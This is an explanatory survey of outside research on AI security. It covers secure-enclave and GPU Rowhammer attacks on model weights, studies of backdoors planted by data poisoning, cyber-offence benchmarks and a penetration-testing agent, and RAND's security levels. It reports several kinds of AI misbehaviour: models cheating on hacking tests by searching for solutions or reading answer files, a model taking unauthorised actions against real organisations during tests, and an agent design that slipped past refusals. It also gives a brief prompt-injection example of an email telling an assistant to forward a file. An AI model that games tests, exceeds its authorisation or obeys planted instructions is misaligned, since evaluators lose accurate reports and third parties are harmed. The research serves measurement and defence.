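The attacker has to open the server and fit the device. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the core of the operating system. The data centre's owner could do this, and a technician there might be able to, but a remote criminal couldn't do it alone.

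Neither AMD nor Intel promised a fix. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation, because its technology isn't designed to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) also left its earlier position on such attacks unchanged. Both responses are consistent with the companies' technical documents, but customers get less protection than the usual sales pitch suggests, since confidential computing is meant to remove the need to trust the machine's owner. The technology still helps against someone who breaks in over the internet. A developer worried about the owner would also need guards, cameras or tamper-proof cases.

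### Memory errors that ruin a model

Computer memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row of memory so often and so fast that charge can leak from the neighbouring rows and turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Researchers had known about these attacks in ordinary computers for more than a decade, but not in the separate graphics chips (GPUs) that run most AI models.

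*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows, on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that people can buy or rent. The University of Toronto researchers caused only eight bit flips in the four sections of memory they attacked, but a single flip was enough to cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%.

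One bit can do so much damage because of how computers store numbers. The models stored each weight in 16 bits, five of which (the exponent) set its rough size. Flipping the most important of these five from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768. The other weights then have little effect on the result.

The attacker and the victim must share a GPU, as some cloud customers do, and the victim's weights must be next to memory the attacker controls. The researchers had switched off error correction, a feature that stores extra bits so the chip can repair mistakes. NVIDIA responded by advising customers to switch it on, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*.

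In spring 2026, researchers published three stronger attacks, GeForge, GDDRHammer and GPUBreach. All three took control of the whole computer by changing the tables that record which program may use which part of the GPU's memory. CyberInsider reported that GPUBreach, also from Toronto, worked even with a standard barrier between the GPU and the computer's main memory. Error correction still blocked all three attacks.

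Then Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to hit the target rows harder between the memory's regular refreshes. They compared the number of flips on the same model of GPU:

| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000 | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Ruined image-recognition models |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Control of the computer, with the memory barrier off |
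| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Control of the computer, with the barrier on |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Control of the computer, with the barrier off |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Control of the computer, with error correction on |

The error correction can repair one wrong bit in each block of 16 bytes and detect two, but three can go undetected. GPUThor caused so many bit flips that some landed in the same block. With error correction on, the A6000 had about one two-bit error an hour, and each one stopped the GPU until someone reset it. The GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop, and the researchers could use the corrupted data in that time.

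The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* states that the attack took control of four types of GPU with error correction on. The GPUThor paper supports this only for the A6000. The researchers rented the other three types from a cloud company that did not let them turn error correction on, so they could only estimate the result. NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August, and four days later OSG (2026), an American network for shared research computing, passed the company's updated guidance on to its members.

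### Do the results carry over to frontier systems?

Universities can buy the same chips that cloud companies rent out, so their hardware results apply directly to other machines with the same parts, though they may not apply to machines with different parts. All five GPU attacks targeted GDDR6 memory, whereas the larger AI chips, such as NVIDIA's H100, use stacked memory called HBM. A company that runs its models only on H100s therefore can't tell from these papers how vulnerable it is. The effect on language models is also uncertain, since the five models that GPUHammer ruined all classified images.

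Findings from data poisoning experiments may not hold for larger models. Developers don't usually publish the size of their best models, but these almost certainly have far more than 13 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't train a series of models up to that size, so they have to look for a trend in smaller ones and judge whether it is likely to continue.

Several results suggest that large models are at least as vulnerable as small ones. The number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed stayed about the same as the models grew 22-fold. They also repeated their fine-tuning experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, although GPT-3.5 needed more of them than Llama. This is direct evidence from a commercial closed model, but an old one. In the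 agent experiment by Hu and colleagues, the success rate over 32 tries rose from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend. They poisoned models to favour one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then fine-tuned them on clean data. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the planted preference, while the largest, with 1.3 billion, kept about 14%. The largest model lost more of the effect even though its training set was about 20 times as large and so contained about 20 times as much poisoned data.

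Hu and colleagues planted a command linked to a specific trigger, while Graf and colleagues planted a general opinion, which ordinary fine-tuning may wear away more easily. Hu and colleagues also trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so their larger models had less clean text per parameter. In real training, the amount of text usually grows with the model. A laboratory could find out which difference matters by planting both the command and the opinion in one series of models and increasing the amount of text with model size.

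Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, mixed random poison into the training data of small models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting normal text. The damage depended on the model's size and on how far training had progressed, so two groups could get different results because they stopped training at different points.

Results also depend on chance. Hu and colleagues trained each poisoned model three times with different random starting points. At 1.7 billion parameters, the success rates ranged from 24% to 84%, so a group with the budget for only one run might have reported either figure. Models of similar size can also need different numbers of poisoned examples. In the German experiment, Qwen3-8B needed about 500, while Google's smaller Gemma-3-4b needed a few thousand, although its training set was also smaller.

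On this evidence, a developer shouldn't assume that size will protect its models from poisoning. But the evidence doesn't show that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in a frontier model sold today. Later training may remove the backdoor, and only the model's developer can test whether it does.

### What the experiments cost

The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by its number of training tokens. Because the tokens usually grow in step with the parameters, a model ten times as large needs about 100 times as much computing. Experiments that train models from scratch therefore rarely go beyond a few billion parameters.

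Hu and colleagues published enough detail to calculate the cost of their work. They trained their largest model on 16 NVIDIA H200 chips for 4.5 days, or 1,728 chip-hours, and the later training took about 100 more. The table assumes a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. Souly and colleagues' paper gives no costs, so their figures are estimates scaled up from Hu and colleagues' largest model. The figure for Graf and colleagues assumes eight chips in each machine.

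| Experiment | Chip-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues: one model with 1.3 billion parameters | 290 | $900 |
| Hu and colleagues: one model with 4 billion parameters | 1,830 | $5,500 |
| Hu and colleagues: all 36 main poisoned models | 37,000 | $110,000 |
| Souly and colleagues: one model with 13 billion parameters | 15,000 | $44,000 |
| Souly and colleagues: all 72 models from scratch | 180,000 | $540,000 |

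Repeating an experiment costs far more than training any single model. A university with a good grant could train one model of 13 billion parameters, but it would struggle to pay for the repeats and controls that make the result believable. Salaries and failed runs would add to the cost. Who can do this work therefore often depends on outside money or computing. Souly and colleagues used two publicly funded British supercomputers for some of their experiments. Hu and Clarke both did their research through a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which has an interest in how people see the security of its models.

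A group can save a lot of computing by starting from somebody else's model. The makers of Pythia published copies saved at many points during its training, so Souly and colleagues could continue training from a copy saved partway through, using poisoned data. A run of 300 steps uses about 0.2% of the computing needed for the full 143,000. Fine-tuning with a small set of extra weights takes even less. Clarke and colleagues also reproduced their effect in a classifier of handwritten digits small enough to train on a laptop.

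Hardware research needs less money but rarer skills. The parts for the TEE.fail device cost less than a conference trip, though the laboratory also needs a server it can risk breaking. A workstation GPU costs a few thousand dollars, and the Toronto researchers spent much of their effort working out NVIDIA's unpublished memory layout. The tests can also use up the equipment, because NVIDIA treats a GPU of this kind as defective after nine uncorrectable errors in one section of memory, or 512 overall. At one error an hour, an experiment that kept hitting the same section could reach the first limit in about nine hours.

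## Measuring what AI can do in cyberattack and defence

Besides studying ways to attack AI, such as poisoned data and faulty memory, outside groups measure how well AI can break into ordinary software and how well it can repair it. Developers and governments use these measurements when they decide who may use a new model. University laboratories built several of the standard tests, some of which are already too easy for the best models.

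### Turning an old flaw into a test

Early tests mostly used "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a system built for the game and retrieves a hidden piece of text. Stanford's Cybench has 40 of them. A program can mark the answers instantly, but a puzzle designer chose each weakness, so success may be a poor predictor of how well an AI can attack real software.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, used 1,507 flaws that programmers had made by accident in 188 open-source projects. The Berkeley researchers took them from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs and records which ones cause a crash. They turned each record into a test in four steps:

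1. They searched the code changes from around the time of the repair for the one that stopped the crash. This gave them a version of the program from just before the repair and one from just after it.
2. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite the programmers' note about the repair as a short description of the flaw, and dropped flaws with vague notes.
3. They ran the original crashing input on both versions, to confirm that only the old one crashed.
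4. They packed both versions into containers, which are isolated environments that behave the same way on any computer.

The agent receives the old source code and the description, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. For example, a program that reads images might not check that one block of the file is at least five bytes long. The agent has to find the missing check, typically among nearly 400,000 lines of code, and build an image with a shorter block that still looks valid enough for the program to open.

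A checking program then runs the agent's input on both versions. The agent succeeds only if the old version crashes and the repaired one does not. If both crash, the agent has probably hit a different flaw. Both versions crashed in 759 cases, and a few of those crashes revealed flaws that nobody had reported. The researchers found 34 new flaws in total, including those from a separate search of 431 projects.

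The check is reliable, but it covers only memory-handling errors, mainly in C and C++ programs. An agent that excelled at stealing passwords from websites would get no credit for that skill.

### Keeping models away from the answers

The flaws and their repairs are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Wang and colleagues compared each model's success on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 11.9% of the older flaws and 12.5% of the newer ones. GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% and 5.6%, a gap that chance would produce about one time in eight. These results are only mildly reassuring, because GPT-4.1 solved just eight of the newer flaws, too few to rule out some help from memory.

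An agent with internet access can also look up the answer during the test. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of attempts, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test's own files. Stern warnings reduced the cheating but didn't end it. An earlier government audit found cheating in only 0.3% of Cybench logs, so a laboratory can't assume that a rate found elsewhere applies to its own test.

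Cutting off internet access works better than a warning and also protects bystanders. In nine of 43 AISI test runs with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. The laboratory should also check that the isolation works, since the July break-in at Hugging Face began during a cyber test.

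### BountyBench and the three parts of the job

CyberGym's main task begins after someone has found the flaw and ends before anyone repairs it. In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tried to cover more of the process. They set up 25 real systems containing 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485.

One system, Lunary, is a platform for AI developers. Its code failed to check whether a user had the right to delete a project, so one customer could delete another's. The researchers made three tasks from each flaw:

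- *Detect*: the agent gets no hint and must find a flaw and write an attack. The attack has to work on the current version and fail on one that the researchers have repaired, or else cause obvious damage such as bringing down the server.
- *Exploit*: the agent gets the details of the flaw and must cause a particular result, such as deleting a named project.
- *Patch*: the agent must repair the flaw. The researchers' attack has to fail afterwards, and the rest of the program has to keep working. Otherwise an agent could pass by removing the delete function altogether.

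These were some of the scores in May 2025, with up to three attempts at each task:

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| The researchers' own agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |

These results do not establish that AI favours defenders. The first two agents are products designed for editing code, and the researchers' own agent shows no advantage in defence. The Patch task also includes a description of the flaw, which a real defender would have to find first. A repair can pass the checks without being complete, because the checks include only the attacks and tests the researchers thought of.

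The rewards give a rough idea of economic value. The paper's total of $69,508 for successful repairs combines the results of eight agents, which often repaired the same flaws. The highest total for a single agent was $14,422.

BountyBench contains 40 vulnerabilities because setting up a system or task by hand took up to tens of hours. CyberGym used an automated process and contains 1,507. Each vulnerability counts for 2.5 percentage points of a BountyBench score, so a small lead means very little.

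### From 18% to 97% in about a year

When CyberGym appeared in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest among models without extended reasoning, at 17.9%. GPT-5 later reached 22.0% with extended reasoning, on a sample of 300 tasks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* by the security company depthfirst. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber reached 85.6% in June, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. The highest published score seems to be TrendAI's 97%, which Gibson (2026) reported in August in *TrendAI ranks first on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark*. TrendAI entered a complete security system, not a single model, so its lead over GPT-5.5-Cyber may come partly from the software around the model.

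CyberGym's main task is therefore saturated, meaning scores are too close to the maximum to separate the best systems. A score of 97% leaves only about 45 tasks unsolved, and some of those may be faulty. depthfirst found failures that came from mismatched descriptions or quirks of the checking software, and argues that the difference between 90% and 95% may not reflect real skill. Cybench is saturated too. AI World reports that Anthropic's scores on it rose from about 17% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 100% with Mythos.

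Saturation has already misled people about how two models compare. According to Epoch AI, a research group, Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing attacks, but the two looked about equally skilled partly because both scored close to the maximum on many tests. Some testers had also used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

BountyBench is harder to judge because few newer scores are available. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page lists results for only ten agents. The earliest scores were already close to the maximum on the Patch task but left plenty of room for improvement on Detect.

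A full score on CyberGym's main task does not mean that a model can find any flaw, since the task includes a description. Without one, GPT-4.1's success rate fell to 3.5%. Newer tests remove such help or ask for more:

- Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, cover discovery, proof and repair for 920 flaws in 139 projects.
- ExploitGym, another project led by Berkeley, asks agents to develop working attacks, as Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) describes. OpenAI reported 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra.
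- BB Arena gives agents 100 private websites and interfaces to attack, with no source code. In November 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, solved 22.

Rebuilding an old test with recent flaws can also make it useful again. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which likewise tests working attacks, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Astra may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. Running a model trained before either set appeared would help to tell these explanations apart.

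Repair gets less attention than attack. Endor Labs, a security company, says most of the cyber tests in Anthropic's launch graph for Claude Fable 5 measured offensive skills. On the company's own test of repairing real code, Fable 5 scored 59.8% for keeping the software working and 19.0% for security. Endor Labs has a commercial interest in showing that AI-written repairs need checking, but the gap between its 19% and the 90% on BountyBench is a good reason to check what each test counts as a "successful patch".

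### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

On a real network, most machines have no obvious flaws and nobody supplies a description. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared AI agents with people under these conditions in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They used a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system, on a large research university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines.

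The researchers, most of them at Stanford, paid ten security professionals $2,000 each and asked for at least ten hours' work. They also built an agent called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns jobs to others that can work in parallel, and a separate module checks their reports. One version used only GPT-5, and the other used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten hours.

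The team took more precautions than most laboratory experiments need. Everyone worked under the university's disclosure policy, which gave the professionals legal protection. A researcher watched each agent continuously and could stop it by ending the program, shutting down the machine or cutting its connection. The university's IT staff also watched the network and repaired every flaw before publication.

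Each valid finding earned points for difficulty and for seriousness:

score = detection difficulty + exploitation difficulty + severity

Severity earned from 1 point for minor information to 8 for a critical flaw. A participant who confirmed a flaw but didn't exploit it lost a fifth of the exploitation points instead of gaining them. For example, if a critical flaw were worth 4 points for detection and 5 for exploitation, exploiting it would earn 4 + 5 + 8 = 17 points, and only confirming it would earn 4 − 1 + 8 = 11.

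| Place out of 15 | Participant | Reports | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| 11 | OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The mixed version's second place doesn't depend much on the formula. It also came second on severity alone, and third on both difficulty and number of valid findings. The GPT-5 version beat half the professionals, though it finished only 0.2 points ahead of the next professional.

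The three GPT-5 entries show how much the surrounding software matters. On Cybench, GPT-5 had scored almost the same with ARTEMIS (48.6%) as with CyAgent (45.9%), but on the real network it scored more than twice as high with ARTEMIS, a difference that Cybench alone would not have revealed.

False reports were the agents' clearest weakness. Five of the 11 reports from ARTEMIS with GPT-5 were wrong, while eight of the ten professionals made no false reports.

 

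In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login because the server had returned "OK", but a person looking at the screen would have noticed that the server had sent it back to the login page. ARTEMIS also struggled with graphical interfaces, and mostly missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found by using one. But it broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on when their browsers would not load the page.

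ARTEMIS with GPT-5 cost about $18 an hour in API charges. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, roughly what an American tester earns on the average salary of $125,034, but the study paid its professionals up to $200 an hour. At those rates, a valid finding cost about $66 from the mixed version and $290 from the professionals. None of these figures includes the cost of the staff who watched the agents.

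Lin and colleagues acknowledge that ten hours is short, since most penetration tests last one or two weeks. The IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked, so the study provides little evidence about evading defenders. Ten people and one run of each agent are too few to establish that ARTEMIS is better than a typical professional. The researchers designed both the agent and the scoring, and an unrestricted gift from OpenAI helped fund the work. The models are now well out of date, so the scores probably understate what a similar agent could do today.

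### What doubles every 4.7 months

ARTEMIS provides a detailed picture of one network at one time. AISI, the British agency, measures a trend using many small, self-contained tasks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. This length, called the model's "time horizon", was 16 minutes of expert time for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

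In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a 16-minute horizon would grow almost sixfold in a year, to about an hour and a half. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, which is less than threefold growth a year.

AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, so the results understate what models can do but remain comparable. The doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

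The measurement has since become saturated as well. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the earlier trend, but AISI cannot say by how much or whether progress has permanently sped up.

Outside groups can also make these estimates. Lyptus Research worked with ten professionals and estimated that AI's offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The two estimates agree, which is encouraging, but neither measures how quickly AI is getting better at attacking a defended company.

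### Who can test an unreleased model

AISI could test a newer version of Mythos Preview because Anthropic gave it access. That version completed both of AISI's simulated networks, including one that no model had finished before. Developers can test their own models at any stage and switch off the safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. A state agency can offer a developer secure facilities and knowledge of real threats, but most universities can offer neither. A developer takes a risk each time it shares a model it has not yet made safe to release.

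Non-profits sometimes get access to a model before its release. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 this way under an unpaid agreement, but it studied the model's AI research skills rather than hacking, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

Universities usually have to wait for the public version of a model, which has its safeguards on. In the ARTEMIS study, Claude Code refused the task and found nothing, while ARTEMIS used some of the same models without a refusal. Open-weight models are now a good alternative. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the Chinese model, whose weights came out in November, matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks.

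### How developers use outside tests

Developers often report scores on academic tests in their system cards. Wang and colleagues list Claude, Kimi and GLM among the models whose developers have reported CyberGym scores. Anthropic included ExploitGym in its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1. Readers can use these scores to compare companies' models, as long as the models had similar tools, time and numbers of attempts.

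The scores can also influence safety decisions. OpenAI used public tests, private tests and expert judgement to decide that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A test of known flaws could not establish this alone, so outsiders still depend on evidence that OpenAI holds.

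### Do public tests help attackers?

A public benchmark gives everyone a set of working targets and possibly a way to train a better attacker. Models can learn by attempting a task many times while training reinforces whatever succeeds. This requires many tasks and a program that marks the answers, and a good benchmark has both. This is already a practical concern, since BB Arena's makers also advertise test systems for AI training.

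Wang and colleagues reply that their data were already public and that programmers had fixed every flaw at least three months earlier. Zhang and colleagues add that the same tools help defenders, similar work is already available, regulators need evidence, and other researchers must be able to repeat the results.

The arguments about evidence and repetition are strong, because developers and agencies have used these tests to judge real models. The claim that publication adds little risk is weaker. If a task takes tens of hours to build, publishing it saves an attacker those hours, even if the flaw was already public. Large developers could build their own training tasks, so smaller groups probably gain the most from published ones.

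A university could publish its method and a sample of tasks, keep the rest private and run other people's agents on request. This would slow saturation, since developers couldn't train on the hidden tasks. But outsiders would find it harder to spot faulty tasks like those in CyberGym, whose researchers found 18 cases in which the original repair was incomplete.

Releasing an agent is riskier than releasing a test. The Stanford researchers published ARTEMIS so that defenders who can't afford frequent professional testing could use it. They also found that its design got past refusals that had stopped other agents using the same models, and that would help attackers as much as defenders.

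## Policy research: threat models, security levels and estimates

Think tanks study security questions that a laboratory can't test, such as whether a foreign intelligence service could bribe an OpenAI engineer. They interview people who have defended companies against spies, read the records of past break-ins, and estimate quantities that nobody has counted.

### How think tanks gather evidence

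Policy researchers get much of their material from interviews and workshops. Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025) turned the discussion at one workshop into *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, which lists tasks for researchers, such as designing a standard inventory of an AI agent's components. The three worked for a security company (Palo Alto Networks), a think tank (RAND) and a research funder (Schmidt Sciences). Workshops are quick and can bring out unwritten knowledge, but the results depend on who attends. Some contributors to this one stayed anonymous, and the report states that it had no formal peer review.

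Incident records show which attacks work in practice. The break-in at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years. A list of attacks that covered only office computers would have missed this attack.

Researchers can also find gaps by studying public documents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* compares existing standards with the threats to AI data centres. It finds that, outside classified sites, the standards rarely require enough protection against spies who pick up stray signals from equipment.

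When no record of a quantity exists, researchers can estimate it by breaking it into parts, putting a range on each part and calculating a total. Two researchers did this for AI chips smuggled into China.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

The best-known work of this kind is *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which RAND (2024) and the company now called Irregular examined what it would take to stop someone from stealing a frontier model. They interviewed 32 experts: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, four former employees of such companies, six government national-security specialists, six security experts from industry and two experts on insider threats.

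The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. They then compiled 38 attack routes in nine groups, from exploiting outdated software to bribing staff and seizing the building by military force. They included a route if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified that it had happened in secret.

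Next, the experts scored how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each route, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed the target was an average technology company with basic security. Success meant getting closer to the weights, not necessarily reaching them.

The researchers defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. A defence belongs to the lowest level at which the attack it prevents scores above 1. If wiretapping scored 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5 for the five classes, defences against it would start at SL4. Eight of the 38 routes follow this pattern. They are out of reach for criminals but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals could overlook all eight.

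The table lists each security level with the resources of the attackers it should stop. RAND's later report on protecting research ideas includes the same definitions of these attackers.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Example of an added defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | A second login step besides the password |
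| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state groups | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
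| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving customers |

Higher levels also require more independent layers of security. SL3 needs two, SL4 four and SL5 eight, because a state may have several secret ways through any one layer. RAND concluded that no company could reach SL5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

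The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought that SL3's defences would stop anybody, and others that no system could seriously hinder a determined major power. They also argued over limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, because such limits give excellent protection to a research machine but much weaker protection to a popular product. By a rough calculation, a two-terabyte model would take about 230 days to leave through a gateway that passes 100 kilobytes a second. But a service sending 20 words a second to each of 100,000 customers needs about 12 megabytes a second, and at that speed the same model could leave in two days.

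RAND's security levels give companies and officials a common vocabulary, which is useful because "strong security" can mean very different things. The evidence that the defences work is weaker. The researchers asked experts which measures each level needs, but they did not test those measures, for example by having ten professionals with $1 million try to break into a company with SL3 defences. RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme.

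RAND's report also covers only theft. IAPS's *AI Integrity* argues that secret tampering with models gets too little attention, and cites the RAND report as an example of work on theft, which has been studied more.

### From weights to ideas

RAND has since applied the method to the techniques that developers use to build better models. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts through a workshop in San Francisco, which half attended in person, and listed 44 attack routes. The experts rated routes that rely on people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, because a researcher can reveal a training method in casual conversation, whereas a company can lock its weights on a few servers. The main defence is to let each employee know only part of the work, which slows research.

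In this study, experts gave yes-or-no answers about whether an attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score therefore shows that many experts considered the attack feasible, but not that they considered it easy.

### Which developers use the levels

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to RAND's security levels in their safety frameworks, which set out how a company will manage severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, so others may refer to the levels too.

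In 2025 Google DeepMind's framework called only for SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, according to Nevo in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. SL2 is not designed to stop organised criminals or a dishonest employee. In April 2026 the company introduced "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change. Those are largely the attackers SL3 is meant to stop, so how far the new level falls below SL3 depends on the actual measures.

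Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could help experts make new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could greatly speed up AI research. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. Its own plans include ambitious research on security and comprehensive logs of its AI development.

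GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains the reasoning behind Anthropic's new policy. The earlier policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them, since it might otherwise fall behind less careful companies. This argument is stronger against pausing unilaterally than against improving security unilaterally, because better security protects Claude's weights whatever OpenAI does, although a thief could still steal a rival's model of similar ability.

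Nevo said in 2025 that OpenAI's framework contained no commitment to concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. He led the RAND study that created the security levels and has an obvious interest in companies adopting them. The framework is public, so readers can check his claim against the current version.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to "adequate cybersecurity protection" for models and the buildings that house them, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). A regulator could also use RAND's levels to help decide what is adequate.

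### The sprint to Security Level 5

In the same 2025 essay, Nevo asked the US government to spend two to three years developing the means to reach SL5. The goal was to have the tools ready, without requiring anyone to use them yet. He argued for public money because a company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, and because a company that spends heavily on security may lose ground to one that doesn't.

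The proposal gave jobs to more than a dozen agencies and offices in five areas:

- For software, the National Security Agency (NSA) would share its methods of auditing code with AI companies. The military research agency DARPA would work on replacing insecure code and on mathematical proofs that programs behave as intended.
- For hardware, agencies would release technology that resists tampering, and the Commerce Department would trace where components come from.
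- For personnel, the government would help companies screen staff with sensitive access and protect them from threats.
- For facilities, the Defense or Energy Department would first build small pilot sites that run finished models. Full-scale, government-owned data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.
- For continuing operations, the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every three months, as a test, using the methods of real spies.

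Gekker and colleagues agree that SL5 requires powers only a government has, such as counterintelligence against foreign agents. The cheaper steps are well justified, because a pilot site or a code audit would be useful even if nobody built an SL5 data centre. The case for spending tens of billions is incomplete, because Nevo doesn't estimate how likely a theft is, how much damage it would do or how much each stage would reduce the risk.

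By July 2026, parts of the technical groundwork were under way. According to the standards body NIST, the US AI Action Plan calls for new standards for highly secure AI data centres, and NIST held a two-day workshop on them. The agenda (NIST, 2026) lists presentations of SL5 requirements for data centres by a speaker from the SL5 Task Force, an SL3 standard by a RAND researcher, and a framework for a standard by a speaker from CAISI, the American testing agency. Work on SL5 has concentrated on choices that companies must make years ahead, such as how they design buildings and buy hardware.

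Days later, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft that compares AI data centres with older supercomputing centres and looks for gaps in their security. The public had until 25 September to comment. These documents could eventually guide construction, but they are a small part of what Nevo requested.

RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) provides a questionnaire for choosing protections for a particular AI system. It is better suited than the SL5 work to a hospital or bank that uses AI but doesn't develop it.

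### Listing weaknesses instead of attacks

In July 2026, RAND researchers Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, classified the weaknesses that make attacks possible. They examined a generative AI system part by part, from its training data to its user interface, and identified 31 classes of vulnerability.

Prompt injection shows the difference between an attack and a weakness. The attack is the planted instruction, such as an email that tells an assistant to forward a file. The weakness is that the model processes its user's instructions and the email as one stream of text and may confuse the two. An attacker could exploit the same weakness with a web page or a calendar invitation. A list of weaknesses would cover all of these attacks with one entry instead of the separate entries that a list of attacks might need.

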